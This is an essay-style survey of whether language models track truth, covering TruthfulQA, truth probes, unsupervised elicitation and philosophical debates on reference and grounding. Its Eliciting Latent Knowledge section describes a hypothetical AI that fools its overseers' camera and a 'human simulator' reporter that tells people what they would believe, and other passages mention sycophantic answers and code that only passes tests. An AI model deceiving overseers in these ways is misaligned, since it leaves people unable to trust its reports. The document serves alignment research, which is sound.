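A language model that predicts text perfectly has to predict the common but false belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis wherever someone would write it. It also has to predict fiction and lies. Like the oracle in Kulveit's second cave, the model receives only what people say, and its score depends on how well it predicts this.

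Suppose that writers who begin "If you crack your knuckles, you" go on to write "will" (get arthritis) 70% of the time and "won't" 30% of the time. If a model gives "will" a probability of $q$, its average pretraining score for that word is

$$0.7\ln q+0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The score is highest at $q=0.7$, where it is −0.61. A model that gave "will" a probability of 1% because the claim is false would score −3.23, so training would push it towards the popular error.

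Whether a claim is true can help a model predict what people write about it. A medical journal will usually deny a false health claim, while a worried relative may repeat it. A model can predict both if it separately encodes what is true and who is writing. Training can therefore favor representing the truth, even though it doesn't reward the model for always writing it. This effect is weaker for errors that nearly everyone shares, because very little text then depends on the truth.

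### Seven years of bad luck

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer with a common misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

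We would expect this if larger models imitate people better, but the test exaggerates the effect. Just over half of the questions are those that remained after Lin and colleagues discarded any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" and irrelevant answers as truthful, which helped the smaller models.

Later training has greatly reduced the problem. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...* describes a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones. They had more trouble when a sentence began with "I believe that" and the belief was false, so tracking what somebody believes is evidently a different skill from tracking the facts.

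### Looking for truth inside the network

A model's answers don't show whether it has a separate representation of the truth, so researchers have trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks them backwards.

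In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and also worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, which the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Some of those changes may not have been lies, since a mathematician's opinion is evidence about a mathematical question.

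A probe trained on every kind of example, including the sycophantic answers, worked well on all of them. The activations therefore contain a general truth signal, but finding it took labelled examples of the cases that the other probes missed. The model may not use this signal much. Adding this probe's direction to the activations made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas adding directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers.

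It is also unclear whether the signal represents truth about the world. One of the "true" statements about fiction was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A probe that classifies both this and a correct statement of water's boiling point as true may be detecting what a well-informed writer would assert in each context.

Probes can also pick up something simpler than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, these probes were almost perfect on such statements but got nearly all negated ones wrong, including "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that had only learned whether a city and a country go together would fail in the same way. In the middle layers, the probes handled negation correctly.

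Other failures persisted in later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. One trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model did encode the information, but in a different direction. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some language models have a consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to how capable a model is.

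### Cleaning a cloud

A model of the world should also distinguish what could happen from what couldn't. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). The last is inconceivable because the phrase makes no sense.

The researchers ran pairs of sentences from different categories through language models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each distinction. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, and often much better. It also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher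 bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. It worked less well in smaller models, where comparing sentence probabilities was better for telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

Lepori and colleagues then used positions along three of these directions to predict how people would judge an event. These are some of their examples for one model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

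| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Prediction from activations | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations also reflect people's disagreement about whether staying awake for five days is possible. This is good evidence that models represent more about an event than how likely someone is to write about it. But people are right that nobody can clean a cloud, so representing what is possible would give the same result as representing what people consider possible. We could distinguish the two only by testing cases where people are wrong.

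### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about cases where people are wrong. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a possible plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

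Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a thief replacing the diamond with a perfect fake, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without inferring that a fake would be on the pedestal, so its activations should contain information about the theft.

The obvious solution is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's activations. People supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

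- The direct translator finds where the activations encode the diamond's location and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If people are right about every training case, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so the data can't show which one the developers have. They disagree about the fake diamond, where the human simulator answers that all is well. Adding cases that fool the labelers would make the problem worse, because only the human simulator would match the mistaken labels.

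One proposed remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, and training will penalise it.

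The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It can detect anything a human operator could come up with, so training again fails to separate it from the direct translator. But the AI system might tamper with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows. None of the 100 checks would reveal this, and the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe.

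Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a remedy as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. Their counterexamples don't show that training would produce a human simulator. They think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a network to answer questions, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed. Which reporter training produces depends on the network's inductive bias, and nobody has shown that this bias reliably favours the translator.

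### Attempts at a solution

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Five years later, there is still no reliable method. One approach uses no human labels, so training can't reward a human simulator for reproducing them. For example, one can search a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its denial confident, opposite values. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as whether a statement is left-wing or right-wing.

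*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods, along with others that use labels only for easier tasks. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the researchers asked which of a collection of political statements were factually correct, the answers from every method except some combinations of probes still matched political leaning better than correctness. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they had no correct answers to compare with.

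*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows the same dependence on what is already prominent in the model. Its method did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun. They designed that task to be impossible, but a developer looking for truth also has to hope that truth is the most prominent concept that fits.

Another approach keeps the flawed human feedback but tells the model how flawed it is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a language model check a user's one-digit additions. The model earned 1 point for correctly disagreeing with the user and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly agreeing. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, they used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The rate of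 false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels, although in three of the nine runs training did not overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

This suggests a model can sometimes extrapolate from poor evaluators to a better one. But the researchers understood this flaw and could check the sums. In the vault example, the label would have to describe an evaluator who understood things no person does, and nobody could tell whether that evaluator would approve the model's answers.

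### When concepts don't match

The direct translator also depends on the predictor having something that can be translated into human concepts. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring simpler reporters, since a human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model depends only on people, while the translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, so at some point the simulator would be simpler. Christiano and colleagues worry less about tidy differences, such as describing the world as atoms rather than objects, than about messy ones, where people might not recognise the network's internal structures as concepts at all.

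The researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it, and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same concepts. For example, a gas has many molecules, but someone across the room mostly needs to know its temperature and pressure.

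Children provide some evidence for this. They can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out most of the likely meanings before they hear it. Researchers have also found many familiar human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks partly match in which things they represent as similar. But those networks learned from human text and photographs, so people may have supplied the shared concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique of Wentworth's programme, questions the programme's progress and its relevance to AI safety. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism that several key claims lacked theoretical support.

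Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be observations of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, and let $\Lambda$ be its temperature. A "natural latent" meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

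The first means that the two parts have nothing in common except the temperature, and the second means that either part alone reveals the temperature. Suppose a second learner makes the same predictions about the observations using another latent variable, $\Gamma$, which also accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The theorem implies that $\Gamma$ must determine the temperature.

To see why, suppose that some value of $\Gamma$ left open whether the gas was at 20 °C or 30 °C. Since the two parts are independent given $\Gamma$, one part could be at 20 °C while the other was at 30 °C, which never happens at equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee. The second learner could use $X_1$ as $\Gamma$, so a concept that is always translatable must be computable from $X_1$ alone, and by the same argument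 from $X_2$ alone.

If the conditions hold approximately, so does the theorem, but some pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may not be simple, and training may not find it. The theorem doesn't cover the fake diamond if the observations are two frames from the vault's camera. Each frame looks the same whether the diamond is real or fake, so neither shows which it is, and the second condition fails.

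## Can a model's words be about things it has never encountered?

Even if a model's concepts translate perfectly into human ones, its words may not be about anything. People can read sentences into marks that mean nothing, so the fact that readers take a model's output "Oslo is cold" to be about Oslo doesn't show that it is. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example of Putnam's in which ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student called Luke sends a friend the same words. Luke's claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

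Luke's message has referential grounding, the connection that makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing. The dispute is over whether a language model's output is more like Luke's message or more like the trail. How much the model knows doesn't settle the question. Luke's message is about Peano even though Luke knows next to nothing about him. A route planner trained on an invented town can have a map that accurately fits a real Norwegian town without being about that town.

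### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can look up any string of characters but finds only more strings, and never connects one to an actual horse or tree. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He had in mind the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face the same problem, although they compute with vectors.

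Harnad's remedy was to connect the symbols to stored impressions of how things look and to the features by which the senses distinguish kinds of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another and leaves open how the sensory representation comes to be about a horse.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, made a similar case against language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk through a telegraph cable on the seabed. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks her, she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude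 that the octopus couldn't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

This has held up poorly as a forecast about language models. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The models may do better because they have more text to learn from, since two islanders might never have mentioned bears, while the web contains plenty of advice about them. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. Even if the islanders never noticed the switch, the octopus's signal for "coconut" would still seem to mean something only to the person who reads it.

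### Three towns and a swap

An old objection to Bertrand Russell suggests that more text does not help, even though a longer dictionary rules out more ways of misreading it. In 1927, Russell argued that we can learn from science only the structure of the world outside our minds, meaning how things are arranged by their relations, but not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Suppose we know only that some relation puts three objects in order. Oslo, Trondheim and Tromsø fit this description, since they can be ordered from south to north. Any three mugs fit it too, because a relation in this sense is just a list of pairs, and we can always write a list that pairs the second mug with the first and the third mug with both. We therefore know only that there are three objects.

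Putnam later applied much the same idea to words. Take a tiny language with names for the three towns and two predicates, and give every expression a new interpretation:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Trondheim |
| "Trondheim" | Trondheim | Tromsø |
| "Tromsø" | Tromsø | Oslo |
| "is the capital" | true of Oslo | true of Trondheim |
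| "is north of" | Trondheim–Oslo, Tromsø–Oslo, Tromsø–Trondheim | Tromsø–Trondheim, Oslo–Trondheim, Oslo–Tromsø |

On the swapped interpretation, "Tromsø is north of Oslo" is true if the pair Oslo–Trondheim is on the new list. It is, so the sentence is still true. "Trondheim is the capital" now says of Tromsø that it has a property which only Trondheim has, so the sentence is still false. In general, let $\pi$ be the swap, $R$ the old list of pairs, and $\pi(R)$ the same list after swapping every town in it. Then

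$$(\pi(a),\pi(b))\in\pi(R)\iff(a,b)\in R$$

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because these words depend only on the truth of the parts. So do sentences about "every town" or "some town", because the language is still about the same three towns. Three towns allow six interpretations, including the usual one, and $n$ objects allow $n!$.

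A model could learn exactly which sentences are true, and that still would not settle whether "Oslo" refers to Oslo or Trondheim. In theorems about identifying latent variables, relabelling is harmless because it changes no predictions, but what a word refers to depends on which label goes with which thing.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) apply a version of this argument to training. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and outputs. Putnam's swap shows that such texts could also be as truthful as ours.

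In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended language models with a different account of meaning, in which a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts. Philosophers call this its conceptual role. Part of the role of "larger" is that if a lake is larger than a pond and the pond is larger than a puddle, then the lake is larger than the puddle. A model can learn such relations from text, and they still hold if we swap what the names refer to.

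But if "Oslo" has the same role on both interpretations, its role can't be what makes it name Oslo, though conceptual role may well be part of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think conceptual role is enough only for a few words, such as "and", that don't stand for things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt it is enough even for those. An electronic circuit can follow the same rule as "and", outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1, while its ones and zeros stand for bright and dim. The rule gives the meaning of "and" only if the things it joins are already claims that can be true or false.

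A more promising reply limits which relations count. The philosopher David Lewis held that words tend to refer to natural kinds and relations rather than arbitrary ones. Being further north is a real difference in latitude, whereas the pairs on the swapped list have nothing in common except that they make the sentences true. This also answers Newman, because learning that three things differ in latitude is informative. The map that researchers found in Llama-2's activations is also informative, because it matches actual coordinates rather than just any relation.

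This limit still allows some swaps, at least in a small language. If "Oslo" meant Tromsø and vice versa, "is north of" meant "is south of", and "is the capital" meant "lies inside the Arctic Circle", every sentence would keep its truth value, and the new meanings would be about as natural as the old ones. A larger vocabulary leaves fewer such swaps, because every word needs its own natural counterpart. But any description of a town's layout, however long, would also fit an exact copy of the town somewhere else. Something other than the pattern has to explain why a name refers to one town and not the other, and the obvious candidate is where the name came from.

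### Borrowing a name

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on history and community, and not only on what its user knows. Luke's message illustrates this. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that he has read only one sentence about Peano, and that it was false. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. He might even be wrong to assume that Peano went by that name when he was alive. Luke still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

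In Putnam's best-known example, the rivers on a planet called Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have said the same things about "water", but each community's word referred to the liquid on its own planet.

Externalism blocks the permutation argument because it does not rely on the truth of sentences to fix what names refer to. It also makes English\* less troubling. Like speakers on the two planets, two models with identical parameters could refer to different things if their training texts came from communities that used the same words for different things.

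Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the usual case against language models wrongly assumes that a model's input is mere form. The strings in that input have histories that lead back to Peano and to Oslo, whether or not the model has access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a community that uses the words to refer, and the main evidence they offer is that models converse in fairly ordinary ways. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Steffen Koch made a stronger claim in 2025, that proper names and some similar terms in a model's output do inherit their reference from the training data.

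Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and lets him reply by thought. He learns to converse and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. If so, reference doesn't require seeing or touching anything outside. The philosopher David Chalmers has similarly argued that thought doesn't require senses. But Izzy has a human mind and evidently wants something, so the example doesn't show that a language model can refer too.

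Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that to borrow a name from another speaker, a person must intend to use it for the same person that speaker did. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark, their "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that reference needs intentions, and that language models lack the right kind.

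They use ambiguous words to argue that meaning requires intentions. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and naturally takes her to mean that kind of bat. On that interpretation, her statement is true. But most people would judge that she said something false, so what "bat" meant depended on her intention and not on the most sensible interpretation. She needn't be able to put the intention into words. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not her concept of the equipment, led her to say it.

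Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have such intentions because its tokens often don't match units of meaning and its training rewards it only for predicting tokens. They add that the same kind of network could process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors would show which kind of data they encoded. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning is intended, but this is true only of the input vector, which the model's layers then revise to suit a passage about caves or cricket.

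Their claim about memory is also too strong. They argue that a model asked how to get from Jackson Heights in Queens to New York University has no memories of either place to consult, only of sequences of tokens. But Llama-2's activations contain a map of places, though a very rough one within New York City. In the rhyming experiment, the model's representation of a planned word also shaped the line it wrote, which is close to their own description of an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behavior.

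These findings don't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because a state that leads a model to write "bat" may not be about bats. But the argument was supposed to settle whether the model's internal states are about anything, so the objection needs support from a theory of what makes a state be about something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the aardvark example to show that a name loses its referent when there is no intention behind its use, but it shows only that a name loses its old referent when someone decides to use it for something else. A photocopier has no intentions, yet the name "Napoleon" on its copies still refers to the emperor. They reply that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a text that somebody wrote, whereas a language model writes new text.

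### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that new text can inherit meaning too. They imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because each word is a copy of a meaningful word and the program reliably preserves the original's sentence structure. A program that printed words at random might produce the same sentence by chance. According to Lederman and Mahowald, its words would still refer, but the sentence as a whole would have no meaning.

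They think that language models are more like the program that replaces names, because whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which of the two it was trained on. If so, a model could write meaningful sentences even if it were a kind of library, with no beliefs or intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English\* to argue against this. If the meanings changed but the statistics didn't, the model would stay the same, so they argue that it responds to the statistics and not to whether the text is intelligible. But a process can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. A photocopier would print the same marks whether the page was in English or English\*, and its copies would still mean what the originals meant.

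Names that weren't in the training data are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts that would let a reader guess who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also suggest asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names. The parts would not have existed when the model was trained.

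If the model has no intentions of its own, someone else's would have to attach the name to its bearer. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who gave feedback during training. But they expect that models without this training could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The developers. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.
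- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt, and the story about Marion Starlight would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader. They find this the most promising answer, but a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand equally well, and that sentence doesn't refer to anything.

They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if treating it as a rational system that has them explains its behavior well. Anyone who thinks this view might be right should therefore count such names as some evidence that models have intentions.

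The strength of that evidence depends on what happens inside the model. Most of the clues about Marion Starlight also fit Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day, so the description alone hardly explains why the name would refer to one man and not the other. Researchers could look for a representation of Robespierre in the activations while the model writes about Starlight. If replacing it with a representation of Saint-Just changed the later clues to fit him, this would be good evidence that the model had attached the name to a particular person. If the model was only adding plausible revolutionary details as it went along, the name probably refers to nobody.

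### Internal states with a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain what makes an internal state be about something without assuming that the system already has intentions. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, using the word "dog" as an example:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | images, sounds and movements represented in the same system |
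| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | an understanding that two speakers work out between them |
| Epistemic | stored facts about dogs |

Apart from the special case of words like "and", only referential grounding connects a representation to something that isn't a representation. The other kinds of grounding assume that something in the system, the speakers or the stored facts is already about dogs. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that referential grounding is the kind that matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

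According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a basic internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training has kept the state for that reason. Carrying information isn't enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a machine at a concert isn't a mistake. A history of selection makes error possible by giving the state a function. For example, pumping blood is the function of hearts because it is why hearts still exist, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning.

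In the same way, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When people look at the Kanizsa figure, they see the outline of a triangle that nobody drew. Some of these neurons fire even though there is no edge, so they misrepresent what is there.

Language models easily meet the condition about information. The world affects what people write, so text contains information about the world, and the model's states contain some of that information too. Most people have only this kind of indirect connection to enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it.

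The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback training can meet it. Suppose that judges rank pairs of answers solely by accuracy, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Training then strengthens the internal states that help produce accurate answers, and they help because they carry information about the facts. So these states acquire the function of tracking those facts. When the model still gives a false answer, it misrepresents the facts and does not just produce an improbable string.

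They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes do this by itself. The Othello network kept an internal board because tracking the real board helped it predict moves. They expect this only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow such strict rules.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has objected that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively minor procedure, determined whether a model's text is about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything, since simple animals have states that are about their surroundings. This reply is fair, but it doesn't resolve a related worry from Lederman and Mahowald, who note that models without feedback training also seem to produce meaningful text. If pretraining grounds only a few domains, most of that text would be about nothing, even when it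 matched a fine-tuned model's output word for word.

On this account, a camera or a body grounds a model's words only if it changes what training selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into steps. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so attaching the body added nothing to what the model's states were about. In a later blog post, they contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training combines images, language and movement. Some states in such a system survive training because they help the system choose successful actions.

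They are also doubtful about CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, because its training rewards only correct matches. This seems too harsh. A network that matches a photograph of a snowy street with the caption "a snowy street" succeeds partly because its states carry information about snow, much as the Othello network succeeded because its states carried information about the board. If predicting moves can give a state the function of tracking discs, it isn't clear why matching captions can't give a state the function of tracking snow.

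A commenter on the blog post raised the opposite worry, that the account is too permissive. Engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as those that hold a machine's temperature steady, until their internal states guide behavior successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept that some of these states are about temperature. They claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands anything. They compare those states to neurons that represent edges without any understanding of what an edge is.

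### Dogs, and horses in bad light

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a harder problem for any such account. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state is about dogs and that the horse caused an error. But the state carries information about both, so we could equally say that it is about dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and that there was no error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The state also carries information about the light reaching the eye and the pattern on the retina, which raises a similar question of whether it is about the dog or one of these.

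*The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, uses this problem against the claim that networks with similar representations are converging on reality. Two networks might both group dogs with badly lit horses. Even if their representations matched perfectly, the match wouldn't show whether both represent dogs and make the same mistake, or both correctly represent a category that includes both kinds of animal. Landau and Keren suggest that Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance similarity gives this worry practical importance, but that correction addresses a different problem. Even if none of the similarity were due to chance, it wouldn't show what the networks represent.

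The standard answer to Fodor is that a state's function determines what it is about. If evolution kept the state because it helped animals respond to dogs, then the state is about dogs, however often horses set it off. Landau and Keren add that researchers should look at which parts of a system use a state and how that state contributes to success or failure. The edits to the Othello board do part of this by showing that the network uses its representation of each square to choose moves.

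For feedback training, though, appealing to function doesn't resolve the disjunction problem. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges rank answers by accuracy, but real judges can rank them only by what they believe to be accurate. A state that helps a model satisfy those judges carries information about both the facts and the judges' beliefs. The same training could therefore produce either a direct translator or a human simulator, and the human simulator's states would have the function of tracking the judges' beliefs.

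This ambiguity is smaller where success depends less on opinion. For example, a robot that doesn't lift the cup has failed, whatever its designers think. Code judged by test cases falls in between, because its function might be to solve the problem or just to pass the tests.

Rhee thinks the debate relies too much on the image of a word "hooking onto" a thing. We can't inspect such hooks in other people, so we judge that they are talking about Paris because they can answer questions about it, accept corrections and tell it apart from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this pattern of descriptions, distinctions and uses a referential profile, and argues that training turns the traces this profile leaves in language into numerical relations inside a model. On this view, a model can have a limited kind of reference, which depends on human practice and involves no human understanding.

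This is a useful addition to externalism, because a word's history doesn't explain how a model keeps track of which Paris a conversation is about. Profiles also fit what probes and edits can measure. But a profile made only of relations between words would stay the same under Putnam's swap, so it can't by itself connect "Paris" to the city. Rhee doesn't claim it can, and relies on the people who wrote the texts for that connection.

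### What each side has to give up

Anyone who agrees that Luke refers to Peano has to give up the premise that text can't supply reference because it is only form. The dictionary and octopus arguments are much weaker without that premise. Sceptics can instead hold, with Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that models lack the necessary intentions. They then have to give up most users' assumption that when a model lists bats among the mammals that can fly, its word "bat" means the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this consequence. They think that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and that people can still learn true things this way.

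Defenders of inherited reference have to argue either that words can refer without an intention or that models do have the required intention. The first is easy to defend for names in established use, since photocopies already refer without any intention. Defenders of conceptual role have to either give up the idea that a name's meaning includes what it refers to or add something outside the pattern of concepts, such as the name's history.

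Coelho Mollo and Millière have to give up the idea that the words of two identical models must mean the same thing. They consider an untrained model that receives, by chance, exactly the same parameters as a trained one. Both models would write the same sentences, but on this account the untrained model's sentences would be about nothing, because no training had given its states a function. Even a brief period of suitable training would begin to change that.

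The name "Marion Starlight" is the hardest case for people who see a language model as a kind of library. They must either deny that the name refers to anyone or find a person whose intention connects it to Robespierre. If the model made that connection itself, it did something that libraries don't do.

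## How can a model get beyond its training data?

A language model that only completes text can't check that text against the world. There are three ways to take a model beyond its training data. Its developers can give it new input, such as this morning's reading from the Oslo weather station. They can let it act and observe the results, for example by choosing which streets the city salts and then counting the crashes. Or they can have it derive facts that its data imply but don't state. If one old record gives the depth of a snowfall as 30 centimetres and another gives its density as 100 kilograms per cubic metre, the model can work out that every square metre of flat roof carried 30 kilograms of snow.

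A model can derive knowledge that nobody had, even though processing its training data adds no information about the world. It can also use new input and action to get facts that the data left out completely.

### Thinking without senses

Many critics of language models hold that thinking requires sensory input. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against this by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The idea goes back to the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they couldn't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still be sure he existed.

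Chalmers starts with arithmetic. It seems conceivable that a pure thinker could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers takes this as a reason to think it possible, unless we discover that all thinking depends on the senses. He then considers theories that might show this, such as the theory that concepts consist of stored sensory impressions, or that thinking always involves the body. He finds good support for the claim that each theory is true of some thoughts, but little for the claim that it is true of all.

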